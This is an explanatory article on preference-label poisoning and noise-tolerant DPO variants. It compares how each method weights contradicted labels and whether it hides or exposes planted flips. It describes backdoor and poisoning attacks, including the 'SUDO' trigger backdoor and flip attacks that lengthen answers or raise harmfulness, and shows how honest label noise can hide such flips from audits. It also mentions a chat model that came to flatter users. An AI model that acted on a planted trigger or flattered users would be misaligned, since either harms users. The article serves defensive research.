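# Does noise-tolerant preference training hide or reveal adversarial feedback?

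## How do models learn from preferences, and how does a hostile label differ from a mistaken one?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after fine-tuning on example conversations. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer somebody preferred. Public collections can contain more than a hundred thousand pairs, and many of their labels mark the worse answer as the better one, an error called a label flip.

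Noise-tolerant training methods aim to reduce the harm from wrong labels by correcting the training loss or giving doubtful pairs less weight. Most of these methods assume that errors are random. An attacker who plants errors deliberately breaks that assumption, and it is unclear whether the method then weakens the attack, strengthens it or removes evidence of it. The answer depends largely on how a single label affects a model.

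### How one label moves a model

The usual starting point is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A reward gap of one gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of three gives it 95%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, then, even honest people sometimes pick the worse answer, and with a gap of one they do so 27% of the time.

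In the older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model r, a separate model that scores answers. For each pair of answers, they minimise −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where w is the answer labelled as preferred and l is the other. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the reference model they started with.

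Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best possible language model under the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so that awkward extra term cancels. What remains is the margin:

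m = β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The margin measures how strongly the model in training favours the answer labelled as preferred, and it is negative when the model disagrees with the label. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises −log σ(m) over all pairs. The gradient of that loss, which sets the direction and size of each update, is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)]

The bracketed term makes w more likely and l less likely. The weight σ(−m) is large when the model's ranking of the two answers contradicts the label and small when it matches.

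Suppose β = 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the better answer by 6 and lowered that of the worse answer by 4. With a correct label, the margin is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, the loss is 0.31 and the weight is 0.27. With a flipped label, the margin is −1, the loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.73. The update then points the opposite way, towards the worse answer, and is 2.7 times as large. If the original margin were 3, flipping the label would raise the weight from 0.05 to 0.95. Plain DPO therefore gives the most weight to labels that contradict what the model has already learned.

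The two weights always add up to one, so flipping a label changes the pair's gradient by β times the bracket, whatever the margin. In a log-linear model, a simplification in which training changes only the weights on fixed features of the text, the bracket is a constant vector v. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds on this property. Because the shift βv is the same at every step, anyone who holds the data can compute before training how much each flip could matter.

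The shifts from many flips add up, and their total depends heavily on which pairs are flipped. Random flips weaken everything the model learns from the labels by a similar proportion, while the parts of the vectors that vary from pair to pair largely cancel. A hundred equal shifts in the same direction add up to a hundred times one shift, compared with about ten times if their directions are random.

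Ordinary mistakes tend to end up with negative margins in real networks too, even though these are not log-linear. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. An AI arbitrator had judged some of the labels faulty after comparing the pairs with similar ones. The trained model favoured the recorded answer in 41% of these faulty pairs, against 71% of clean ones. The rest of the data had outweighed most of the faulty labels, an effect that many noise-tolerant methods rely on to identify which labels to discount.

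### What a wrong label depends on

In the standard model of random noise, which *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adopts, every label has the same probability ε of being flipped, regardless of the pair it describes. ε lies between zero and one half, and at one half the labels would carry no information. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulated this kind of noise, then tried to remove it by discarding pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. The filter did not lower the error rate in the remaining data, because labels on clear-cut pairs had been flipped as often as labels on close ones.

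Systematic noise depends on the content of the pair. Two of Gao and colleagues' simulated annotators made most of their mistakes on close calls, and the same filter worked against these annotators. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) models the flip probability as varying with the length of the answers, how improbable the model finds their wording, and the size of the margin. These features don't change when the two answers are swapped, so the method can learn that errors are more common in pairs with a large difference in length, but not that the errors favour the longer answer.

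Real errors often lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency was systematically skewed one way in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, which random noise would seldom do.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker flips labels to achieve a goal. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who can flip at most K labels (the attack budget) and picks the set that moves training towards a model the attacker has chosen. The goal may be a general change in behaviour or a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the trigger is a word such as "SUDO" at the end of a harmful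 request, and the attacker labels the more harmful answer as preferred whenever that word is present.

A label that prefers a long, poor answer to a short, good one could come from a slip of the finger, a habit of rewarding length, or somebody who wants the model to ramble, and nothing in the single record shows which. The difference lies in the process that produced the labels and shows only across many of them. Work on noise sometimes ignores this difference. Xu and colleagues count malicious alteration among the outside causes of flipped labels, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, list adversarial feedback next to annotator error and unclear instructions. Gao and colleagues found little difference in harm between their three kinds of accidental noise at equal rates, and concluded that the rate is what matters. But they measured the average quality of answers, so their conclusion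 need not hold for an attacker, who may care about only one behaviour on one kind of prompt and can leave the average unchanged.

Hostile labels need not be false. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user ask the model to flip a coin and give one of two statements, one true and one invented, and then upvote the invented one. Either statement follows the prompt, so a reviewer who checks only whether the preferred answer follows the instruction would find no clear error. Training on these votes still taught the model the invented statement.

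### Who could plant hostile labels

Paid annotators are the most studied possible source of hostile labels. Rando and Tramèr model their attacker on an annotator in the project that produced HH-RLHF, where the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. Such an annotator cannot write the answers, but can insert a trigger into the prompt and then rank the worse answer higher. Assigning the two tasks to different people would hinder this attack, at least for an annotator working alone. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also treats compromised annotators as a real concern, but calls the feasibility of such attacks unclear.

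Ordinary users have less control over the data, but they don't need to be hired to provide feedback. They choose the prompts and rate the answers, all of which the model writes. Companies train on these ratings. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an update to the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025 added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI suspects that this change, combined with others, helped make the model flatter people, even without an attacker.

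Someone who contributes to a public dataset can influence models trained by developers who never hired them, since reusing published pairs is cheaper than collecting new ones. A contributor controls whole records, including the answers. The dataset's host has even more power because it sees every pair before choosing which labels to change. *RLHFPoison* (2023) assumes this kind of access and presents it as the worst case.

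A labelling platform occupies a similar position. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used the company Scale AI, which received prompts and candidate answers and returned choices. Nothing suggests that Scale misused its position. But a dishonest platform, or an intruder in its systems, could alter labels from many honest workers at once, and a check on individual workers would then wrongly implicate them.

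### How many ordinary labels are wrong?

Papers on noise-tolerant training often open by stating that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. The figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who gathered error rates from earlier work. Cao and colleagues repeat it as the share of pairs that may be "corrupted or inconsistent". Gao and colleagues included only one rate for human labels, 19–37%, which they attribute to crowd workers. The other rates are for AI judges and reward models.

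That one human entry traces to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study of how well AI judges match people. Its 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, whom the study classes as experts and considers more skilled than crowd workers. Pairs of them agreed on 81% of questions when both picked a winner, and on 63% when ties counted as a third option, which gives disagreement rates of 19% and 37%. So the well-known range began as a rate of disagreement between skilled people, and its upper end includes cases where only one person saw a tie.

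*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also reports agreement rates for judgements of summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) does so for the labels used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

| Source | Who compared answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | The authors, choosing the best of four | about 60% (chance: 25%) |
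| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | The authors and hired labellers, best of four | 38% on sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Hired labellers, best of two | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers, best of two | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labellers who produced training data | 72.6% |
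| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | A separate group of labellers | 77.3% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Expert-level labellers, ties left out | 81% (chance: 50%) |

The rate at which two people disagree is different from the rate at which each makes errors. If a question has a right answer and two people each get it wrong independently at rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement of 19% then implies that each errs about 11% of the time, and 28% implies about 17%. Both error estimates are below the range that papers usually quote, but they could be too low, since people who share a bias make the same mistake and count as agreeing.

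Song and colleagues measured errors in HH-RLHF more directly, using an AI arbitrator that compared each pair with a similar but conflicting one. It found fault with 14.9% of randomly chosen training pairs and 18.4% of random test pairs. These figures are close to what the agreement rates imply, though the method is different and the judge is itself a model. The count also depends on which arbitrator is used. Arbitrators from three companies all gave the same verdict on only 48% of the test pairs. One arbitrator alone confirmed 191 errors in the test data, while requiring all three to agree gave 38. An error rate of 10–20% seems reasonable for datasets like these, but there is no agreed standard of truth to check it against.

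### Why ordinary error gives cover

Even a 15% rate of honest errors can hide an attack. If 100,000 pairs include 15,000 wrong labels and an attacker flips 500 correct ones, the error rate rises from 15% to 15.5%. Those 500 labels are 0.5% of the data, a share at which Rando and Tramèr already saw their backdoor take hold in a reward model. An auditor who rechecks 1,000 random pairs should expect about 150 wrong labels without the attack and 155 with it, but chance alone commonly moves the count by 11 in either direction. The auditor also does not know that the honest error rate was 15%.

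Checks on individual annotators have the same problem. If an honest annotator who agrees with colleagues 73% of the time starts flipping one label in ten, agreement falls to about 68%. That is still within the range for honest labellers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where agreement ran from roughly 65% to 85% depending on the labeller and the difficulty of the comparison. In the 2019 project with Scale, low agreement, even among the project's own authors, had already complicated quality control.

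Developers also have little reason to be alarmed by wrong labels. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used a language model that is small by current standards, training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model beat its starting version, by less than ten points. A team that sees a 15% error rate and a model that keeps improving will probably continue training.

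### Two senses of hiding and revealing

Whether noise-tolerant training hides an attack can be a question about the model or about the data. For the model, the question is whether the trigger still works, or the model still leans towards the attacker's goal, compared with a model trained on clean labels. The question about the data is whether someone can still see evidence of the attack by inspecting the preference pairs and whatever the method recorded about them. The most useful of these records is the reliability weight, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how much the method relies on a given label.

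Even without any noise-tolerant method, poisoned feedback can escape a routine evaluation while remaining visible in the dataset. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models kept their normal accuracy on clean test prompts with as much as 10% of the training data poisoned, so they would have passed such an evaluation. But the same odd word ended thousands of prompts in the dataset.

A defence can limit the effect of hostile labels without producing evidence of them. One of the methods that Yang and colleagues propose removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, ranked by the length of the shift βv. That length is the same whichever answer is labelled as preferred, so the ranking cannot show which labels somebody changed, and the method does not identify them in any other way. The model may be safer, but the annotator who planted the flips remains employed for the next round of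 data collection.

Reliability weights can expose planted pairs without fully protecting the model. Suppose a method gives these pairs a weight of 0.3. An auditor who sorts by weight finds them near the bottom, but the model has still learned something from each. If the developer deletes the weights after training, the auditor loses this lead. The worst outcome is that the method gives the planted pairs high weights. The backdoor then works, and the auditor finds the attacker's pairs among those rated most reliable.

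## How do noise-tolerant methods decide which labels to believe?

Early noise-tolerant methods apply one correction to the whole dataset, based on an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and record nothing about individual pairs. Later methods reduce the influence of labels that conflict with the model's predictions, and some of them calculate a reliability weight for each pair. Nearly all of these formulas depend on the margin m.

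Noise-tolerant methods try to restore the confidence a model loses when its training labels are noisy. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *ROPO* how random noise affects plain DPO. Suppose a share p of people would prefer answer A, and each label flips with probability ε. Answer A then wins in a share p + (1 − 2p)ε of the recorded labels, and a fully trained DPO model reproduces that share. With p = 80% and ε = 30%, the share falls to 62%. Answer A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't restore it.

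### One correction for every pair

Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss, −log σ(m), so that ℓ(−m) is the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 technical note, mixes the two:

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m)

DPO's gradient factor σ(−m) sets how hard a pair pushes the model towards the recorded answer. Here it becomes σ(−m) − ε, where ε is the developer's estimate of the flip rate. With ε = 0.3, the factor reaches zero at a margin m of about 0.85 and is negative above that, so training stops pushing towards the recorded answer once the model gives that label a probability of 70%.

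Chowdhury and colleagues object that the cDPO loss is biased. Suppose everyone would agree on which response in each pair is better, but 30% of the labels are flipped at random. Plain DPO trains the model to 70% confidence in the right label, because that label appears 70% of the time. cDPO softens these already noisy labels by the same 30%, which lowers the confidence to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

Their own method, robust DPO (rDPO), subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

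[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If each label flips with probability ε, the average of this expression over the possible flips equals the loss on the clean label. The gradient factor becomes σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which is DPO's factor plus a constant. When ε = 0.3, the constant is 0.75.

The constant applies to flipped labels too, so rDPO makes each wrong label push harder in the wrong direction, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The method still works because most labels are correct. For example, suppose the model already favours the better answer by a margin of 2 on ten similar pairs, and three of the ten labels are flipped. DPO produces seven pushes of 0.12 towards the better answer and three of 0.88 towards the worse one, for a net push of 1.8 towards the worse answer. Under rDPO, the seven pushes are 0.87 each and the three are 1.63 each, for a net push of 1.2 towards the better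 answer, the same as DPO would produce from ten clean labels. The errors cancel only if wrong labels are mixed in with similar correct ones at the assumed rate, so the method can fail if the flips are concentrated on one kind of prompt.

At this flip rate rDPO's factor never falls below 0.75, so rDPO keeps widening the margin on pairs the model already ranks as labeled. At a margin of +2 its factor is about seven times DPO's. The loss on a single pair also has no minimum, so a network large enough to fit every pair separately could keep lowering the loss by widening margins that are already wide. The paper's guarantees assume that the model's scores stay within fixed limits, which rules this out.

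Both methods assume random noise at a rate the developer knows. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose this rate, ε, by testing several values on held-out data. Even with the right value, their bound on rDPO's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so matching the accuracy of DPO on clean data takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is about 6 times as many at a 30% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

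### Weights that fall as the loss rises

A single flip rate is hard to estimate and may not describe the errors well. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, therefore looked for a correction that doesn't need one. They distinguish poor answers in the data from wrong labels. Lowering β, the strength of the tie to the reference model, helped DPO cope with poor answers. It did not rescue a model trained with 40% of its labels flipped. Their method, Dr. DPO, changes how the losses in a batch combine:

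−β′ log [average of σ(m)^(1/β′)]

A pair's gradient factor is then DPO's σ(−m), multiplied by σ(m)^(1/β′) and divided by the batch average of σ(m)^(1/β′). When the model's ranking contradicts the label, σ(m) is small and the pair counts for less. A small β′ reduces the weight of such pairs more sharply, while a very large β′ brings back plain DPO. Wu and colleagues give β′ = 0.5 as an example of a cautious setting and β′ = 2 as a tolerant one.

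Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimization, which normally prepares a model for the worst case. It considers datasets close to the real one and trains the model on the one where it does worst, which gives hard examples more weight. Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO in these terms, but its formula favours the nearby dataset on which the model does best, so it gives less weight to labels the model contradicts. Dr. DPO has no explicit model of how errors arise, but it can only help if most of the labels with high losses are wrong.

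Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, set a stricter standard that they take from robust statistics. A loss is *redescending* if a flipped pair's influence falls to zero as the model's disagreement with it grows without limit. DPO fails, because its factor rises towards 1. At ε = 0.3, cDPO's rises towards 0.7 and rDPO's towards 1.75. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

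−(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ)

with γ = 2 as the default. Differentiating gives a gradient factor of γ(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ σ(−m)². With γ = 2 this peaks at a margin of zero and vanishes in both directions, so the pairs that drive training are those on which the model is undecided.

Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that fail their test. This is correct when every pair in a batch is strongly contradicted, because the small values cancel in the division. But in a mixed batch, Dr. DPO's factor for a strongly contradicted pair also goes to zero.

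Hölder-DPO doesn't need the flip rate, but it makes another demanding assumption, that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable for gross errors. If the better answer leads by a margin of 3, a correct model gives the flipped label a probability of 5%, and squaring it (γ = 2) gives 0.002. If the margin is only 0.5, the probability is 38% and its square is 0.14, which is not negligible. Ordinary annotators make many of their mistakes on close calls like this.

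ROPO trains with a loss that gives less weight to labels the model strongly contradicts, drops the pairs with the highest losses, and then repeats both steps. It assumes that labels are flipped at random at a single rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is constant. With these losses, random flips shrink the differences in expected loss between good and bad models but don't change their order, as long as the flip rate is below one half.

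### A separate weight for each label

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, treats the correctness of every label as something to infer. It assumes that annotator k labels correctly with a fixed probability η, the annotator's reliability, whatever the pair. The method uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. The estimation step applies Bayes' rule to get a reliability weight for each label:

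w = σ(m) η / [σ(m) η + σ(−m)(1 − η)]

The same weight can be written as σ(m + log(η/(1 − η))), so the log-odds of the annotator's reliability are added to the margin. A reliability of 0.9 adds 2.2, so the weight drops below one half only when the model's margin against the annotator's label is more than 2.2.

The refitting step trains the model on w ℓ(m) + (1 − w) ℓ(−m) and resets each annotator's reliability to the average weight of that person's labels. In practice, each batch moves the reliability only a tenth of the way towards the new average. Suppose an annotator with a reliability of 0.90 has three labels with margins of +2, 0 and −2. Their weights are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.55, which average 0.81. Resetting the reliability to 0.81 would lower the weight of the label with margin −2 from 0.55 to 0.37, even though neither the pair nor the model had changed. Many datasets don't record who supplied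 which label. For these, Cao and colleagues treat all the labels as one annotator's, and η becomes an estimate of the dataset's overall accuracy.

When weights are recalculated for every batch, as in the published algorithm, a very low weight weakens a label's effect on training but does not reverse it, provided the annotator's reliability η is above one half. The paper says that such a weight turns training towards the opposite answer, but the gradient factor simplifies to w − σ(m), where w is the weight and m is the margin, and this is positive whenever η is above one half. A label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 therefore always moves training towards the answer the annotator chose, although the factor is only 0.05 at a margin of −5.

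Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, present a method, RW-DPO, that can reverse a label outright. Each pair has its own weight w, and the model of the recorded label is

P(label as recorded) = w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)

A weight w of 1 gives plain DPO, a weight of one half makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it. Without a penalty, the best fit would set w to 0 for every label the model contradicts. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on u = −log w, equal to λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ and constant after that. The penalty rises as soon as w drops below 1, which keeps most weights at exactly 1. Because it then levels off, it stays finite even when a label is completely reversed.

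RW-DPO starts with an ordinary DPO run. It then divides all margins by a robust measure of their spread, so a margin of −2 means the model contradicts the label by two typical deviations. A label keeps a weight of 1 if the model supports it or contradicts it by less than a chosen cutoff. For the rest, a closed-form formula lowers the weight as the contradiction grows. The model then trains with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

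Whether reversal happens depends on the settings. In their language-model experiments, Luo and colleagues used a cut of 0.85 and let the penalty flatten only at a weight of 0.005. With these settings, a label at −2 receives 0.66 in the first update and would settle near 0.64 if the model stayed the same, well short of reversal. With a cut of 1 and a flattening point of 0.3, every label contradicted by more than about 1.9 deviations falls to zero after repeated updates.

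RW-DPO's theory lets the chance of a label error depend on the pair's content, but it requires the initial DPO run to point roughly in the right direction. The paper also proves that, with one annotation per pair and a flip as likely as not, any method has at least a 1/(1 + e^|m|) chance of misjudging whether a label is flipped, even if the true margin m is known. At a margin of 2, that is 12%. Sorting 20,000 labels without a mistake would require a margin of about 10 on every pair.

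*PLC-DPO* (2026) takes an intermediate approach. It uses a fixed formula to convert each pair's margin into probabilities that the label is clean, that it is flipped, or that the pair is really a tie, and its training loss blends the three cases.

### The same three margins under each rule

The table gives the gradient factor for a pair where the model favours the recorded answer (+2), one where it favours neither answer (0) and one where it favours the other answer (−2). A positive factor pushes the model towards the recorded answer. cDPO and rDPO use a flip rate of 0.3. Dr. DPO uses a β′ of 1 and takes the three pairs as its batch. Hölder-DPO uses a γ of 2, and RE-PO uses an annotator reliability of 0.9. RW-DPO uses its language-model settings, a spread of 1 and a single update.

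| Method | Margin +2 | Margin 0 | Margin −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| rDPO | 0.87 | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| RE-PO | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| RW-DPO | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| *RE-PO's reliability weight* | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| *RW-DPO's reliability weight* | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

Comparisons along a row mean more than comparisons down a column, because a different learning rate would rescale a whole row. Under DPO, the contradicted label counts more than seven times as much as the supported one. rDPO reduces that ratio to about two by raising both numbers. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO treat the two labels alike at these settings. RW-DPO is the only method here under which the contradicted label counts less than the supported one.

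A reliability weight is also a poor guide to how much a label still influences the model. RE-PO's push is 0.43, its largest of the three, at a weight of 0.55, while RW-DPO's is 0.09 at a higher weight of 0.66. The two weights aren't directly comparable, because RE-PO's is the probability that the label is correct after taking the margin into account, whereas RW-DPO's enters the formula before the margin does.

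### Results under random flips

Most of these methods beat plain DPO in their designers' own experiments. In a common test, GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, has to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scores the results from 0 to 1. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, the same score as DPO trained on clean labels. They also used the same corrections to train a separate reward model, followed by reinforcement learning. The scores were 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the debiased loss.

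Fujisawa and colleagues ran almost the same test and got a different ranking. Hölder-DPO scored 0.94 at 40% flips, ahead of every other method they tried, including rDPO. Its score ranged from 0.90 to 0.96 as γ varied from 1 to 8. They trained for three passes over the data, compared with fewer than two in the earlier experiment. A loss whose gradient never vanishes could suffer from longer training, though neither paper tests that explanation.

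The differences were smaller on larger models. Fujisawa and colleagues also trained on OASST1, a multilingual collection of conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers. With Ministral-8B, the win rates were 58.0% for DPO, 57.4% for rDPO, 60.6% for Dr. DPO and 63.1% for Hölder-DPO. The methods ranked in the same order on a 12-billion-parameter model. Liang and colleagues report that, with ROPO, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by at most 4% in tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

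RE-PO's best-known results come from a different kind of test, with no added flips. Cao and colleagues trained models on answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised this rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. Adding it to IPO, a related method that uses a squared loss, raised the rate for Llama-3-8B from 43.6% to 48.3%.

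These gains depend on tuning. The 35.5% came from a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave between 30.9% and 31.4%, which still beat DPO, but by less than half as much. On this measure, simple label smoothing, the idea behind cDPO, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and loss.

The runs also treated all labels as coming from one annotator, so they did not use RE-PO's main feature. MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 human annotators, is a better test of that feature. On MultiPref, the rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Cao and colleagues did randomly flip labels in a separate experiment with a model of half a billion parameters. When one simulated annotator became steadily less accurate and another stayed the same, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the accuracy of both.

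Luo and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random and repeated each run three times. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. The table shows how often a reward model preferred each method's responses to those of DPO trained without added flips.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
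|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The global corrections performed worse as the noise increased, even with the right flip rate, and cDPO did worse than no correction. The two per-pair methods performed steadily. They also beat DPO without added flips, so part of their advantage comes from something other than correcting those flips. The original labels may contain mistakes, or training less strongly on contradicted pairs may itself be useful.

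Luo and colleagues measured where PLC-DPO applied its correction and found that the share falling on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, as it would if the method chose pairs at random. RW-DPO applied between 26% and 51% of its correction to flipped pairs, about twice what chance would give, yet PLC-DPO's win rates were just as good. A method can therefore protect a model from random flips without locating them, which matters to anyone who wants to use its weights to identify flipped labels.

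Random flips are also easier to handle than flips that depend on a feature of the pairs. In simulations with a simple linear model, Luo and colleagues separated errors in the strength of the learned preference from errors in its direction. Under random flips, rDPO restored lost confidence, cutting DPO's overall error from 0.63 to 0.41, but left the error in direction unchanged at 0.38. When the flips depended on an irrelevant feature of the pairs, DPO's error in direction rose to 0.59, and the best method, RW-DPO, reduced it only to 0.57.

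A test by Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, supports the same conclusion. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and flipped labels based on answer length. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO.

### Agreement with the model as evidence

RE-PO and RW-DPO use different mathematics, but both treat a label as probably right if the model in training agrees with it. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO measure that agreement using only the margin. RE-PO also uses the annotator's record, but that record is an average of earlier weights, which also came from margins.

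Some recent variants replace or supplement the margin. The method of Cho and colleagues gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply when the model's parameters are shifted slightly. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens, the word fragments that make up an answer, by comparing the probabilities the model gives them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) trains a small network to set the weights so that the model's preferences stay the same when someone rewords the prompt. All three still take their evidence from the model being trained and have no trusted set to compare it with.

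The model that judges the labels was trained on those same labels. This does little harm when the noise is random, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones on every kind of prompt and the model eventually learns to agree with them. Liang and colleagues calculate that, with 30% of labels flipped and pairs on which 60% of people agree, DPO's loss is certain to rank a clean label above a flipped one only when the model's probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, 17–42% of the labels RW-DPO flagged as suspect had actually been flipped, and a second pass over the data raised this to 24–50%.

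Whether the model first learns toward the correct labels or the wrong ones matters more than how fast it learns. RW-DPO's objective has the same value if every label is reversed and every weight w becomes 1 − w, so only the initial DPO run determines which of the two solutions it finds. Luo and colleagues note that a minority of flipped labels can mislead this run if the flips depend on the content of the pairs. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could place high confidence in wrong labels if it started from a badly misaligned model. If wrong labels were consistent enough to teach the model their own ranking, they would have positive margins, and both methods would give them high weights.

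## How little poisoned feedback does an attacker need?

In published experiments, attacks have required anywhere from half a percent of the data to half of it. The share depends on what the attacker wants, whether a trigger confines the change to a few prompts, and which training stages the attacker can reach. If annotators split the work equally, one annotator supplies 5% of the labels in a team of 20 and half a percent in a team of 200.

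Researchers in these experiments planted the poison themselves, usually in public datasets. The studies from 2023 and 2024 used models such as LLaMA-7B and Llama 2, which are weak by current standards. Some of the thresholds were different in later tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3.

### Flips that change general behaviour

*RLHFPoison* tested an attack that makes a model give longer answers, which cost more for customers who pay by length. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, choosing pairs where the flip would reward a much longer answer but make little difference to safety. They then trained LLaMA-7B on the result with RLHF. The poisoned model gave longer answers than a cleanly trained one on 73.1% of test prompts, and its average answer length was 86 tokens, up from 63. When the researchers instead flipped random pairs whose rejected answer was longer, the model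 gave longer answers on 57.1% of prompts. The random flips also did more visible damage, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the selected flips.

Making a model harmful in general takes far more poisoned feedback. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, flipped safety labels in HH-RLHF and trained Mistral 7B with DPO. Without a trigger, flipping a carefully chosen quarter of the labels had about the same effect as flipping half of them at random. Every honest safety label in the dataset counteracted this attack, whereas few labels in the first study had much to do with length.

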